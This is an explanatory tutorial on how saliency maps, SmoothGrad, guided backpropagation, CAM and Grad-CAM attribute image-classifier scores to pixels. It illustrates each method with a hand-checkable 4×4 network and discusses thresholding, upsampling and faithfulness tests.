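# Saliency maps and Grad-CAM for image classifiers: how they are computed, thresholded and combined

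## What is an attribution map, and what is it computed from?

An attribution map gives each location in an image a number for its importance to one output of an image classifier. The map usually appears as a heatmap over the image, with warm colours where the numbers are high. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for maps with the same shape as the input. A map on a coarser grid serves the same purpose once it is enlarged to the size of the image.

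Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It records how strongly the score for a class responds to a small change in each pixel. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) moved the computation to a late layer of the network, which produced a coarser map made of broad patches. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Explainability* that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms, although some of these words name quantities that can disagree completely. From here on, "saliency map" means only the pixel-gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues.

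### From pixels to a class score

A grey image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and a colour image has three such grids. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products. The sums from one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map, which has high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, also called channels. Each filter in the next layer runs over all of them at once.

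Between layers the network applies a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This step makes depth useful, because without a ReLU or a similar function, any stack of layers collapses into one linear layer. Birchfield (2026) shows this algebraically in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model. Many networks also use pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map, which shrinks the map and makes it less sensitive to the exact position of a pattern. A filter that moves two or more pixels at a time (its stride) also shrinks the map.

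The receptive field of a cell in a feature map is the region of the original image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow with depth. For example, two stacked layers of 3×3 filters cover the same region as one 5×5 filter. Late cells therefore respond to whole object parts, but they locate those parts less precisely. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) describes this trade-off for its own maps. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely used classifier, has a 14×14 grid with neighbouring cells 16 pixels apart.

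The rest of the network, its head, turns the last feature maps into one number per class, the class score or logit. A final function, the softmax, converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that sum to one. Simonyan et al. and Selvaraju et al. both use the score before the softmax, because a map computed from the probability would mix evidence for one class with evidence against the other classes. For example, if two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to −1 raises that probability to 0.95, even though the first score has not changed.

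### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a 4×4 grey image is divided into four 2×2 patches. The network has two filters, W1 = [1, −1; 0, 1] and W2 = [0, 1; 1, 0], where the semicolon separates the rows. The filters move with stride 2, so they cover one patch at a time. In the top-left patch, [2, 0; 1, 2], the first filter gives 2×1 + 0×(−1) + 1×0 + 2×1 = 4 and the second gives 0 + 1 = 1. In the top-right patch, the first filter gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Applying both filters and the ReLU to all four patches produces two 2×2 feature maps, A1 = [4, 0; 1, 0] and A2 = [1, 2; 1, 4].

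The head has one weight for each cell of each feature map, with V1 = [2, 1; 0, 1] for the first map and V2 = [1, −1; −1, −1] for the second. It multiplies each cell by its weight and adds the products. The first map contributes 8 and the second −6, so the class score is 2.

| Patch | Pixels | A1 | A2 | Head weights (V1, V2) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | [2, 0; 1, 2] | 4 | 1 | 2, 1 | 9 |
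| Top-right | [0, 1; 1, 0] | 0 | 2 | 1, −1 | −2 |
| Bottom-left | [1, 0; 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 0, −1 | −1 |
| Bottom-right | [0, 2; 2, 1] | 0 | 4 | 1, −1 | −4 |

The last column groups the same sum by patch instead of by feature map. Only the top-left patch raises the class score; the other three lower it. These contributions are exact because no filter spans two patches, the head only adds, and the network has no constant terms. Painting the top-left patch black (all zeros) lowers the score by 9, from 2 to −7, and painting only the bottom-right patch black raises it by 4, to 6. For any combination of patches, the change in score is the sum of their individual effects.

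Within a patch, the contributions of individual pixels don't necessarily add up to the contribution of the whole patch. If we blacken the pixels of the bottom-right patch one at a time, restoring each before the next, their contributions are 0, −3, −2 and 0. These sum to −5, but the whole patch contributes −4. The pixel that contributes −3 keeps the first filter's sum below zero, so blackening it alone makes the sum positive and lets it through the ReLU. Such interactions occur throughout large networks. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared can give pixel values that add up correctly for every subset of pixels unless the model behaves linearly. They also showed that the size of the grey square used to cover parts of a photograph changes which parts appear important.

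### What a gradient measures

The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes and all the others stay fixed. Raising the second pixel of the top row from 0 to 1 lowers the first filter's sum in that patch from 4 to 3 and raises the second filter's sum from 1 to 2. With head weights of 2 and 1, the score changes by −2 + 1, so the gradient is −1.

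Backpropagation computes the gradients for all pixels in a single backward pass, rather than by changing one pixel at a time. It does this by multiplying the rates of change of successive layers. A ReLU passes the gradient back only where its input was positive, and a max-pooling window passes it only to the cell that held the maximum. If the pass stops at a feature map, it gives the gradients with respect to that map's cells, which Grad-CAM uses to compute its weights.

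A gradient describes only how the score responds to small changes in the image. Simonyan and colleagues present it as a linear approximation of the score near the given image. For example, the bottom-right pixel of the small image has a value of 1, and only the first filter gives it any weight. That filter's sum there is −1, so the ReLU outputs zero. A slight change to the pixel doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0. But raising the pixel to 3 makes the sum positive, so the ReLU's output is no longer zero and the score rises by 1.

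### From numbers to a heatmap

Displaying the map takes two more steps, and both can mislead. One rescales the numbers to the range from 0 to 1. A common rule sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum, which turns the four contributions into 1 for the top-left patch and 0 for the rest. Another rule subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. It gives 1, 0.15, 0.23 and 0, and a viewer will take the bottom-left patch for weak support although it lowers the score. Both rules discard the scale. If every head weight were a hundred times smaller, the class score would be 0.02 and the heatmap would look the same, so equal brightness on two photographs need not mean equal evidence.

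The other step, upsampling, stretches a coarse map to the size of the image. Copying each value into its block keeps the blocks visible. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation when they combine their map with a pixel-level one. This places each coarse value at the centre of its block and blends between the centres. It gives the map with 1 in the top-left patch and 0 elsewhere a top row of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The third pixel gets 0.25 even though it belongs to the top-right patch, which contributes −2. This blending produces the soft outlines of a Grad-CAM heatmap. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM computes 196 values, which interpolation expands to about fifty thousand.

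### Location, sensitivity and contribution

People use the same heatmap to judge where the object is, which pixels the score is sensitive to, and which regions contributed to the score.

An object's location is a fact about the photograph, so an annotator can draw a box around a car without any network. A good classifier may still have used something outside that box. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the road contributed to the model's answer, a map that correctly marks the road scores lower when the test compares it with the car's box. The paper makes the same point about cows and grass.

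Sensitivity and contribution both concern the model, but they can rank inputs differently. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, where the capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) distinguishes the two by their units, which are units of output per unit of input for sensitivity and units of output for contribution.

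Either can be zero while the other is not. The second pixel in the top row of the small image has a gradient of −1, but its value is already 0, so blackening it changes nothing. Conversely, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the input is responsible for the whole output, but the gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) treats this as a basic defect of using gradients as attributions. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the same mismatch in a regression experiment, where the plain gradient was near one for each of three inputs with linear effects. That value describes the slope, not what each input added to a particular prediction. It seems fairer to say that the gradient measures slope correctly, but people often use it to measure contribution.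 *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of map separately.

A patch's contribution depends on the baseline it is compared with. The contributions in the table, 9, −2, −1 and −4, compare each patch with black, or zero, which is the usual baseline in this literature. Compared with a uniform grey of value 1, the same patches contribute 5, −1, 1 and −3, so the bottom-left patch's contribution changes from negative to positive.

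### How researchers test a map

Nobody has an equivalent of that table for a real network. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* calls this lack of ground truth the big issue with all of these methods, so researchers use two kinds of indirect tests instead.

Localisation is how well a map's high values fall on the annotated object or region. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced the pointing game, which scores a hit if the map's maximum lies on the annotated object and a miss otherwise. The published version allows a margin of 15 pixels so that coarse maps are not penalised. On the VOC07 photographs, the baseline of always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5%, against 76.0% for a gradient map of VGG-16. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one other category in view, the centre scores 42.6% and the gradient map 56.8%.

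Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on, whether or not that is the object. A faithful map can therefore fail to locate the object. If the annotated object fills the bottom-right patch of the small image, a map of the true contributions is perfectly faithful but misses in the pointing game, because it peaks at the top left.

Deletion and insertion tests, as Petsiuk and colleagues formulated them, are meant to measure faithfulness. Deletion removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and tracks the class probability. A faster drop gives a smaller area under the curve and indicates a better map. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas, and a faster rise indicates a better map. If we use the score in place of the probability on the small network, deleting patches from the highest contribution to the lowest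 takes the score from 2 to −7, −6, −4 and 0. If a map wrongly ranked the bottom-right patch first, the first deletion would raise the score to 6.

The outcome on photographs depends partly on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so they insert pixels into a blurred image. For deletion, they fill the removed pixels with a constant value, since a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that are more spread out. The choice of test can therefore bias a comparison between a pixel-level saliency map and a 14×14 Grad-CAM map, regardless of what either map shows about the model.

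## How is a saliency map computed at the input, and why does it look noisy?

Simonyan and colleagues start with a linear classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S(I) = w·I + b. Here I lists the pixel values, w holds one weight for each pixel and b is the constant. The size of a pixel's weight directly measures its importance, because raising the pixel's value by one unit changes the score by exactly that weight, whatever the image.

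Near an image I₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates a deep network's class score as S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. Collecting the constant terms into b gives the form of a linear classifier, w·I + b. Unlike a linear classifier's weights, w changes from image to image, so the resulting map applies only to I₀, not to the class in general.

After the image has run through the network, backpropagating from the score of a chosen class to the pixels gives one gradient value for each pixel and colour channel. The saliency map uses the absolute values of these gradients, and for a colour image it keeps the largest of the three at each pixel. A pixel with gradients of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1 for red, green and blue gets the value 0.5. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

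The brightest pixels on the map are those that need to change least to move the score by a given amount. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object and used thresholded maps as a starting point for segmenting it. The derivation does not guarantee that bright pixels lie on the object, because the Taylor expansion involves only the score and the pixels.

### The saliency map of the small network

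In the 4×4 example, the gradient arriving at each feature-map cell is that cell's head weight. The ReLU passes this weight back only if the filter's sum was positive, and the weight then multiplies the filter. Both filters are active in the top-left patch, so the gradient there is 2×W1 + 1×W2 = [2, −1; 1, 2]. In the top-right and bottom-right patches, the first filter's sum was −1, so only the second filter contributes, and the gradient is −1×W2 = [0, −1; −1, 0]. The bottom-left patch has the same gradient because the head gives the first filter a weight of 0 there.

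| Patch | Pixels | Gradient | Sum of magnitudes | Input × gradient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | [2, 0; 1, 2] | [2, −1; 1, 2] | 6 | [4, 0; 1, 4] | 9 |
| Top-right | [0, 1; 1, 0] | [0, −1; −1, 0] | 2 | [0, −1; −1, 0] | −2 |
| Bottom-left | [1, 0; 1, 0] | [0, −1; −1, 0] | 2 | [0, 0; −1, 0] | −1 |
| Bottom-right | [0, 2; 2, 1] | [0, −1; −1, 0] | 2 | [0, −2; −2, 0] | −4 |

Half of the total magnitude, 6 of 12, falls outside the only patch that supports the class. The map correctly shows that the score is sensitive to those six pixels, but brightening any of them lowers the score, and taking the absolute value hides that. If every head weight changed sign, the score would be −2 and the top-left patch would become the strongest evidence against the class, yet the saliency map would be the same.

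Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give a practical reason for dropping the gradient's sign. A white ball on a dark background gives a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative one, although both are evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on the photographs of ImageNet, a collection widely used to train classifiers. On handwritten digits, which are always white, a positive gradient indicates support for the class, so the sign is worth keeping.

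### Input × gradient

Multiplying a pixel's gradient by its value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, gives an estimate of the pixel's contribution to the class score. In the linear classifier, this product is the pixel's own term in the sum. For the small network, the last columns of the table show that the patch totals match the true contributions and add up to the class score. This holds because the network has no constant terms. If its layers had constants, the total would generally differ from the score.

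Input × gradient is less reliable for individual pixels. The top-right pixel of the bottom-right patch contributes −3, but its input × gradient is −2, because the gradient doesn't include the effect of the first filter switching on. Multiplying by the input also doesn't help where the score has gone flat, because the gradient there is zero and so is the product.

Input × gradient is always zero where a pixel's value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. Which pixels drop out depends on the preprocessing. Many networks first subtract an average colour from the image, as Simonyan and colleagues did, and then the pixels near that average vanish from the map.

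Input × gradient often looks sharper than the plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports a small gain for input × gradient, which scored 0.20 against 0.18 for the saliency map. The maps were computed for a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer classifier, and scored by subtracting the deletion result from the insertion result.

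### Why the score and not the probability?

Simonyan and colleagues used the class score rather than the probability, both for saliency maps and for generating an image that the network assigns to a class as strongly as possible. They explained the choice when discussing image generation, saying that the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. When they maximised the probability, the class was hard to see in the generated images.

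For two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two score gradients. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map removes it and leaves only the difference. A probability map therefore shows which pixels shift the choice between the classes, while a score map shows which pixels change one class's score, even if they change the other score equally.

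A class score's gradient can be misleading because adding the same quantity to every score can change the gradient but not the softmax probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. Suppose we add five times the bottom-right pixel of the small image to every class score. The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient at that pixel goes from 0 to 5 and it becomes the brightest point on the map. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this argument to show that score gradients can have any structure while the predictions and training loss stay fixed. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise describes models that are equivalent near an image but have very different score maps. How large a shared term ordinary training leaves in the scores has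 to be measured. Subtracting one class's gradient from another's removes the shared term.

### Where the noise comes from

The saliency map of a photograph usually looks like a scatter of bright dots, only somewhat denser around the object. A few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile before display. Without the cap, the map can be almost entirely black. Backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, so the scatter must come from the function the network computes.

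One possible explanation for the noise is that the network really does rely on scattered pixels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested this with pixels they knew to be useless. They replaced the top-left 10×10 corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs, with random values and trained a network on the result. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its saliency maps were not zero in the corner. The researchers concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful". That seems too strong, because a nonzero gradient means that the score does respond to the corner, so the network had not learned to ignore those pixels completely. The experiment does show that a bright pixel need not carry any information about the class.

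Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to filters that let irrelevant features through the ReLU along with relevant ones. In 100 images, they switched off activations in intermediate layers, some on the object and some on the background. Switching off object activations reduced the class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class more than switching off background activations did. Yet when they inspected the feature maps by eye, background features seemed to be kept about as often as object features. They also traced the gradients backwards through Inception v4, another image classifier. Background gradients were small in the late layers and grew with each multiplication on the way to the pixels.

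The gradient can jump between nearly identical images. In the small network, suppose the last pixel of the bottom-right patch rises from 1.99 to 2.01. The first filter's sum there goes from just below zero to just above it, and its ReLU becomes active. The class score barely moves, but the patch's gradient jumps from [0, −1; −1, 0] to [1, −2; −1, 1], and the sum of its absolute values rises from 2 to 5. A large network has many such thresholds, and a slight change to a photograph can cross some of them.

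Smilkov and colleagues looked for these jumps in a trained network. They gradually added noise to a photograph, too little for a person to notice, and plotted the gradient at a single pixel as the noise increased. The gradient fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest gradient in the image, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. They called the idea a conjecture, and a plot of one pixel is only weak evidence for it. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) gives it some theoretical support. It shows that gradients in plain feedforward networks increasingly resemble white noise as depth increases, and that connections that skip layers greatly reduce the effect. That analysis covers networks at initialisation, before training.

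Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) later ran a controlled test in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, training networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. They measured the noise as the average spatial frequency of the gradient, which is high when values change abruptly from pixel to pixel. Across three datasets, one of them at two image sizes, sharper bends gave higher frequencies. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, replacing the ReLU with a rounded version lowered the average frequency from 0.390 to 0.202 (in units of one ten-thousandth). The sharp bend of the ReLU is therefore a cause of the noise, at least in the plain convolutional networks they trained.

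**Patterns from stride and pooling.** In three patches of the small network, the gradient is the same diagonal pair, [0, −1; −1, 0], although the pixels differ. The pattern is a copy of the second filter, repeated every two pixels because the filter moves with stride 2. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect on a 16×16 image made entirely of ones, by applying the filter [1, 1; 1, −1] with stride 2, adding up the outputs and taking the gradient. The filter multiplies each pixel by only one of its four weights, so the gradient is a regular grid of 1s and −1s even though the image is uniform.

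Max pooling adds its own pattern because it passes the gradient to only one cell in each window, while average pooling divides it evenly. Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient back through a ResNet-50 and found that its share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so this part of the noise doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced this noise, and they saw the same in VGG-16.

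Muzellec and colleagues regard these high frequencies as uninformative. With these frequencies filtered out of the gradient, they could still use it to predict the scores of slightly altered images almost as accurately as before. Filtering also raised the saliency map's insertion-minus-deletion score from 0.18 to 0.28. This increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had chosen the filter's cutoff to maximise that score, though on other images. Filtering lowered the map's score from 0.40 to 0.39 on another measure, which correlates a map's values with the effect of blanking random sets of pixels. They attribute this drop to the measure's bias towards high frequencies.

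Mehrpanah and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that the high frequencies belong to the function the network computes and a method removing them explains a different, smoother function. The two views can be reconciled, because a gradient component that alternates from pixel to pixel affects the score only if the change to the image alternates in a similar way. Moving or dimming an object mostly doesn't produce such a change, but an adversarial perturbation, a nearly invisible change designed to fool the classifier, can. The noise may therefore reflect the network accurately but still be useless for finding the regions that matter.

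Herdt and colleagues' attempt to remove the grid pattern fits this reading. They trained smoother replacements for the strided layers of several networks. The maps became smoother, and ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. But when they computed maps inside the networks with DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a blank image, the insertion score improved by only 2.14% while the deletion score worsened by 11.8%. They suggest that strided layers make the original network depend more on some pixels than on others, in which case part of the grid accurately described the model.

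Training also affects how noisy a saliency map looks. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images makes the maps cleaner. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares normal training, which gives noisy and diffuse maps, with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Adversarial training gave sparser and sharper maps, but they were sometimes brittle. Also smoothing the feature maps inside the network made the saliency maps more coherent. All these methods produce a different classifier, so they don't help explain one that already exists.

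### SmoothGrad

For an existing classifier, Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, computes a gradient map M for every copy and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)], with each ε drawn from N(0, σ²).

If the last pixel of the bottom-right patch in the small network is exactly 2, the first filter's sum is 0. With slight noise added, the ReLU is active in about half of the copies. The average gradient approaches [0.5, −1.5; −1, 0.5], midway between the values on either side of the threshold, and no longer depends on a change of 0.01 in one pixel.

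Averaging doesn't help with the original image, however, because every filter sum that matters to the score is at least 1 away from zero. With noise of 10% of the pixel range, a standard deviation of 0.2, almost none of the noisy copies push one of these sums across zero, and half of the magnitude still lies outside the supporting patch. SmoothGrad removes fluctuation but leaves stable sensitivities in place, including those of pixels that count against the class.

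Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings, 5–20% and about 50 copies, to clean maps of how training images influence a prediction. Computation time grows with the number of copies. Muzellec and colleagues needed 46.6 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.78 seconds for plain saliency maps.

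Taking the absolute value before averaging can give a different map from taking it after. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a blurred model, whose score for each image is the average score over noisy copies of that image. The average of the absolute values is not the gradient of any such model. Mehrpanah and colleagues object that even the signed average therefore explains the blurred model, not the original.

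Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye for a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than the plain gradient's, especially for objects on uniform backgrounds. Muzellec and colleagues also measured an improvement, with an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.23 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for the plain gradient. Stability improved more, with the distance between the maps of an image and of its noisy copy falling from 0.67 to 0.22. SmoothGrad also introduces some noise of its own. The added noise pushes a pixel already at full brightness out of the valid range in about half of the copies, so the network receives inputs that no photograph could contain. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise to such samples and puts their share at 12.62% in a simple experiment.

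### Changing the backward pass

Other methods keep the single image and alter what happens at each ReLU. Let z be the ReLU's input during the forward pass and R the signal that arrives from above during the backward pass. The signal that continues downwards is:

- **Plain gradient:** R if z > 0, otherwise 0.
- **Deconvolution:** R if R > 0, otherwise 0.
- **Guided backpropagation:** R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0.

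Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed deconvolution to show which pattern in an image activated a particular cell of a feature map. Deconvolution runs the network in reverse. At a max-pooling layer, it puts each value back where the maximum had been. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the filters flipped vertically and horizontally. Zeiler and Fergus removed the negatives because feature maps after a ReLU have none, so a reconstructed feature map shouldn't either. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from this treatment of the ReLU, deconvolution matches ordinary backpropagation.

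Deconvolution relies on the recorded positions of the max-pooling maxima to tie its result to the image. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced a network without max pooling, so there were no such positions to record, and deconvolution failed to give recognisable pictures of its higher layers. The paper therefore proposed guided backpropagation, which adds the condition z > 0 from the plain gradient to deconvolution. This restores the link to the image through the pattern of active ReLUs.

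If we start from the class score of the small network, the three rules give these maps:

| Patch | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | [2, −1; 1, 2] | [2, −1; 1, 2] | [2, −1; 1, 2] |
| Top-right | [0, −1; −1, 0] | [1, −1; 0, 1] | [0, 0; 0, 0] |
| Bottom-left | [0, −1; −1, 0] | [0, 0; 0, 0] | [0, 0; 0, 0] |
| Bottom-right | [0, −1; −1, 0] | [1, −1; 0, 1] | [0, 0; 0, 0] |

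Deconvolution puts the first filter's pattern on two patches where that filter was inactive. Guided backpropagation removes these marks because z was negative there. It also removes the second filter's marks because their head weights are negative, so only the supporting patch remains. In a deep network, guided backpropagation applies the same rule at every ReLU, so positive and negative signals no longer partly cancel on the way down to the pixels. Such cancellation is one way a plain gradient can vary erratically between neighbouring pixels.

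In the cleaner picture, the three patches that lower the score look the same as patches with no effect, and the result is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that guided backpropagation and deconvolution essentially recover parts of the input image, regardless of the network's decision. This would explain why their pictures are easy to read but less sensitive to the chosen class. Smilkov and colleagues found that, in photographs of two objects, guided backpropagation separated the classes least well of the methods they compared.

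The small network doesn't show this weakness, since reversing all its class weights moves the guided map from the top-left patch to the other three. But it has only one ReLU layer, directly below the class weights. In a deep network, the class weights enter only at the top, and every layer below discards negative signals in the same way for every class.

Guided backpropagation scored 0.31 on Muzellec and colleagues' insertion-minus-deletion metric, compared with 0.18 for the saliency map. This doesn't refute the image-recovery argument, because a map that traces the edges of a prominent object can rank useful pixels highly even if it would look much the same for another class.

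## How does Grad-CAM compute its map at the last convolutional layer?

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the feature maps of a late layer, so the gradient never goes through most of the ReLU and pooling steps that make a saliency map noisy. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the map in five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the chosen layer.
2. Backpropagate from the class score S to these maps. This gives a gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every cell (i, j) of every map.
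3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and apply a ReLU: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)).
5. Upsample L to the size of the image.

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, each with a 14×14 feature map. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel, which reduces 100,352 gradients to 512 weights, and then uses these weights to sum the feature maps into one 14×14 grid. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a partial linearisation of the layers above, meaning that Grad-CAM treats those layers as if they multiplied each feature map by a single number and added up the results.

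In the small network, the gradients at the two feature maps are the head weights, V1 = [2, 1; 0, 1] and V2 = [1, −1; −1, −1]. They average 1 and −0.5, so the weighted sum is

1 × [4, 0; 1, 0] − 0.5 × [1, 2; 1, 4] = [3.5, −1; 0.5, −2],

and the ReLU leaves [3.5, 0; 0.5, 0]. Dividing by the maximum gives the top-left patch a value of 1 and the bottom-left patch 0.14. After bilinear upsampling to 4×4 pixels, the left-hand column reads 1, 0.79, 0.36 and 0.14. A viewer would take the top-left patch for strong support and the bottom-left patch for weak support, but the bottom-left patch actually contributes −1.

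### Why the last convolutional layer?

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Deeper layers respond to more meaningful content, such as object parts, but the fully connected layers at the top lose the spatial arrangement. The last convolutional layer is the deepest one that keeps it. In VGG-16, maps from progressively shallower layers looked worse at locating the object.

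Upsampling the map relies on the assumption that each cell represents the pixels directly beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the same assumption in CAM, Grad-CAM's predecessor, "a huge leap of trust", but accepts it as roughly right because convolutional networks keep local information in place. In VGG-16, however, a cell in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, so a bright cell can depend on pixels well outside the bright area.

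### CAM as a special case

Zhou and colleagues introduced Class Activation Mapping (CAM) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. The pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, Fₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j), and the linear layer computes the class score S = Σₖ wₖFₖ. Changing the order of the two sums gives

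S = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)].

The expression in brackets has one value for each cell, and these values form the CAM map. Their sum equals the class score, apart from the factor 1/Z and any constant term.

For such a network, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM except for the ReLU and a constant factor. The mean weights each cell by 1/Z, so the gradient at every cell is wₖ/Z. Averaging these equal gradients gives αₖ = wₖ/Z, so the weighted sum is the CAM map divided by Z. Rescaling the map removes this factor.

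Grad-CAM works on networks with a wider range of final layers than CAM does. VGG-16 ends in three fully connected layers, so using CAM means replacing them and retraining. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, the retrained network misclassified 33.40% of ImageNet photographs, up from 30.38% for the original. For the network's top prediction, CAM had a localization error of 57.20%, compared with 56.51% for Grad-CAM. CAM did slightly better over the top five predictions.

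### What averaging loses

When pooling follows the feature maps, all the gradients in a map are equal, so averaging them changes nothing. The small network's head weights each cell separately, so the gradients within a map differ. In the bottom-left cell, the head weights are 0 for the first feature map and −1 for the second. Both activations are 1, so the cell's contribution is 0 − 1 = −1. Grad-CAM instead uses each map's average gradient, 1 for the first and −0.5 for the second, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

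Gradient × activation avoids this error by multiplying each activation by its own gradient before summing over the channels. It gives the true contributions, [9, −2; −1, −4], which sum to the class score of 2. Grad-CAM's values before the ReLU sum to 1. They would be the exact contributions if the network's head had a weight of 1 for every cell of the first feature map and −0.5 for every cell of the second.

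The discrepancy comes from how gradients and activations vary together. In the first feature map, the activation is highest where the head weight is highest, so the channel contributes 8, while the average weight times the total activation gives 5. In the second map, the activation is highest where the weight is negative, so the channel contributes −6, while the same calculation gives −4. Averaging the weights therefore drops +3 from the first channel's contribution and −2 from the second's.

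*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) points out that a single weight can only preserve a feature map's pattern of high and low values or invert the whole pattern. If the gradient in one cell differs in sign from the rest, averaging the gradients loses that difference. *MetaCAM* (2023) likewise notes that cells with negative gradients can receive a positive weight from the average, which highlights the wrong area.

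*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) compares several variants of Grad-CAM, including XGradCAM, which gives more influence to gradients where the activation is high. XGradCAM computes each channel's weight by dividing the sum of gradient times activation by the sum of activations, which gives 8/5 = 1.6 and −6/8 = −0.75 in the small network. The map before the ReLU is [5.65, −1.5; 0.85, −3]. These values sum to the class score of 2, but the bottom-left patch still appears as support because each channel has only one weight.

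### What the ReLU removes

The final ReLU sets every cell with a negative weighted sum to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that such cells probably belong to other classes in the image. They tested the ReLU on ImageNet by drawing a box around the bright part of each map and comparing it with the annotated box. Without the ReLU, the localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This supports using the ReLU to find objects, but it discards information needed to explain the score, which also depends on evidence against the class.

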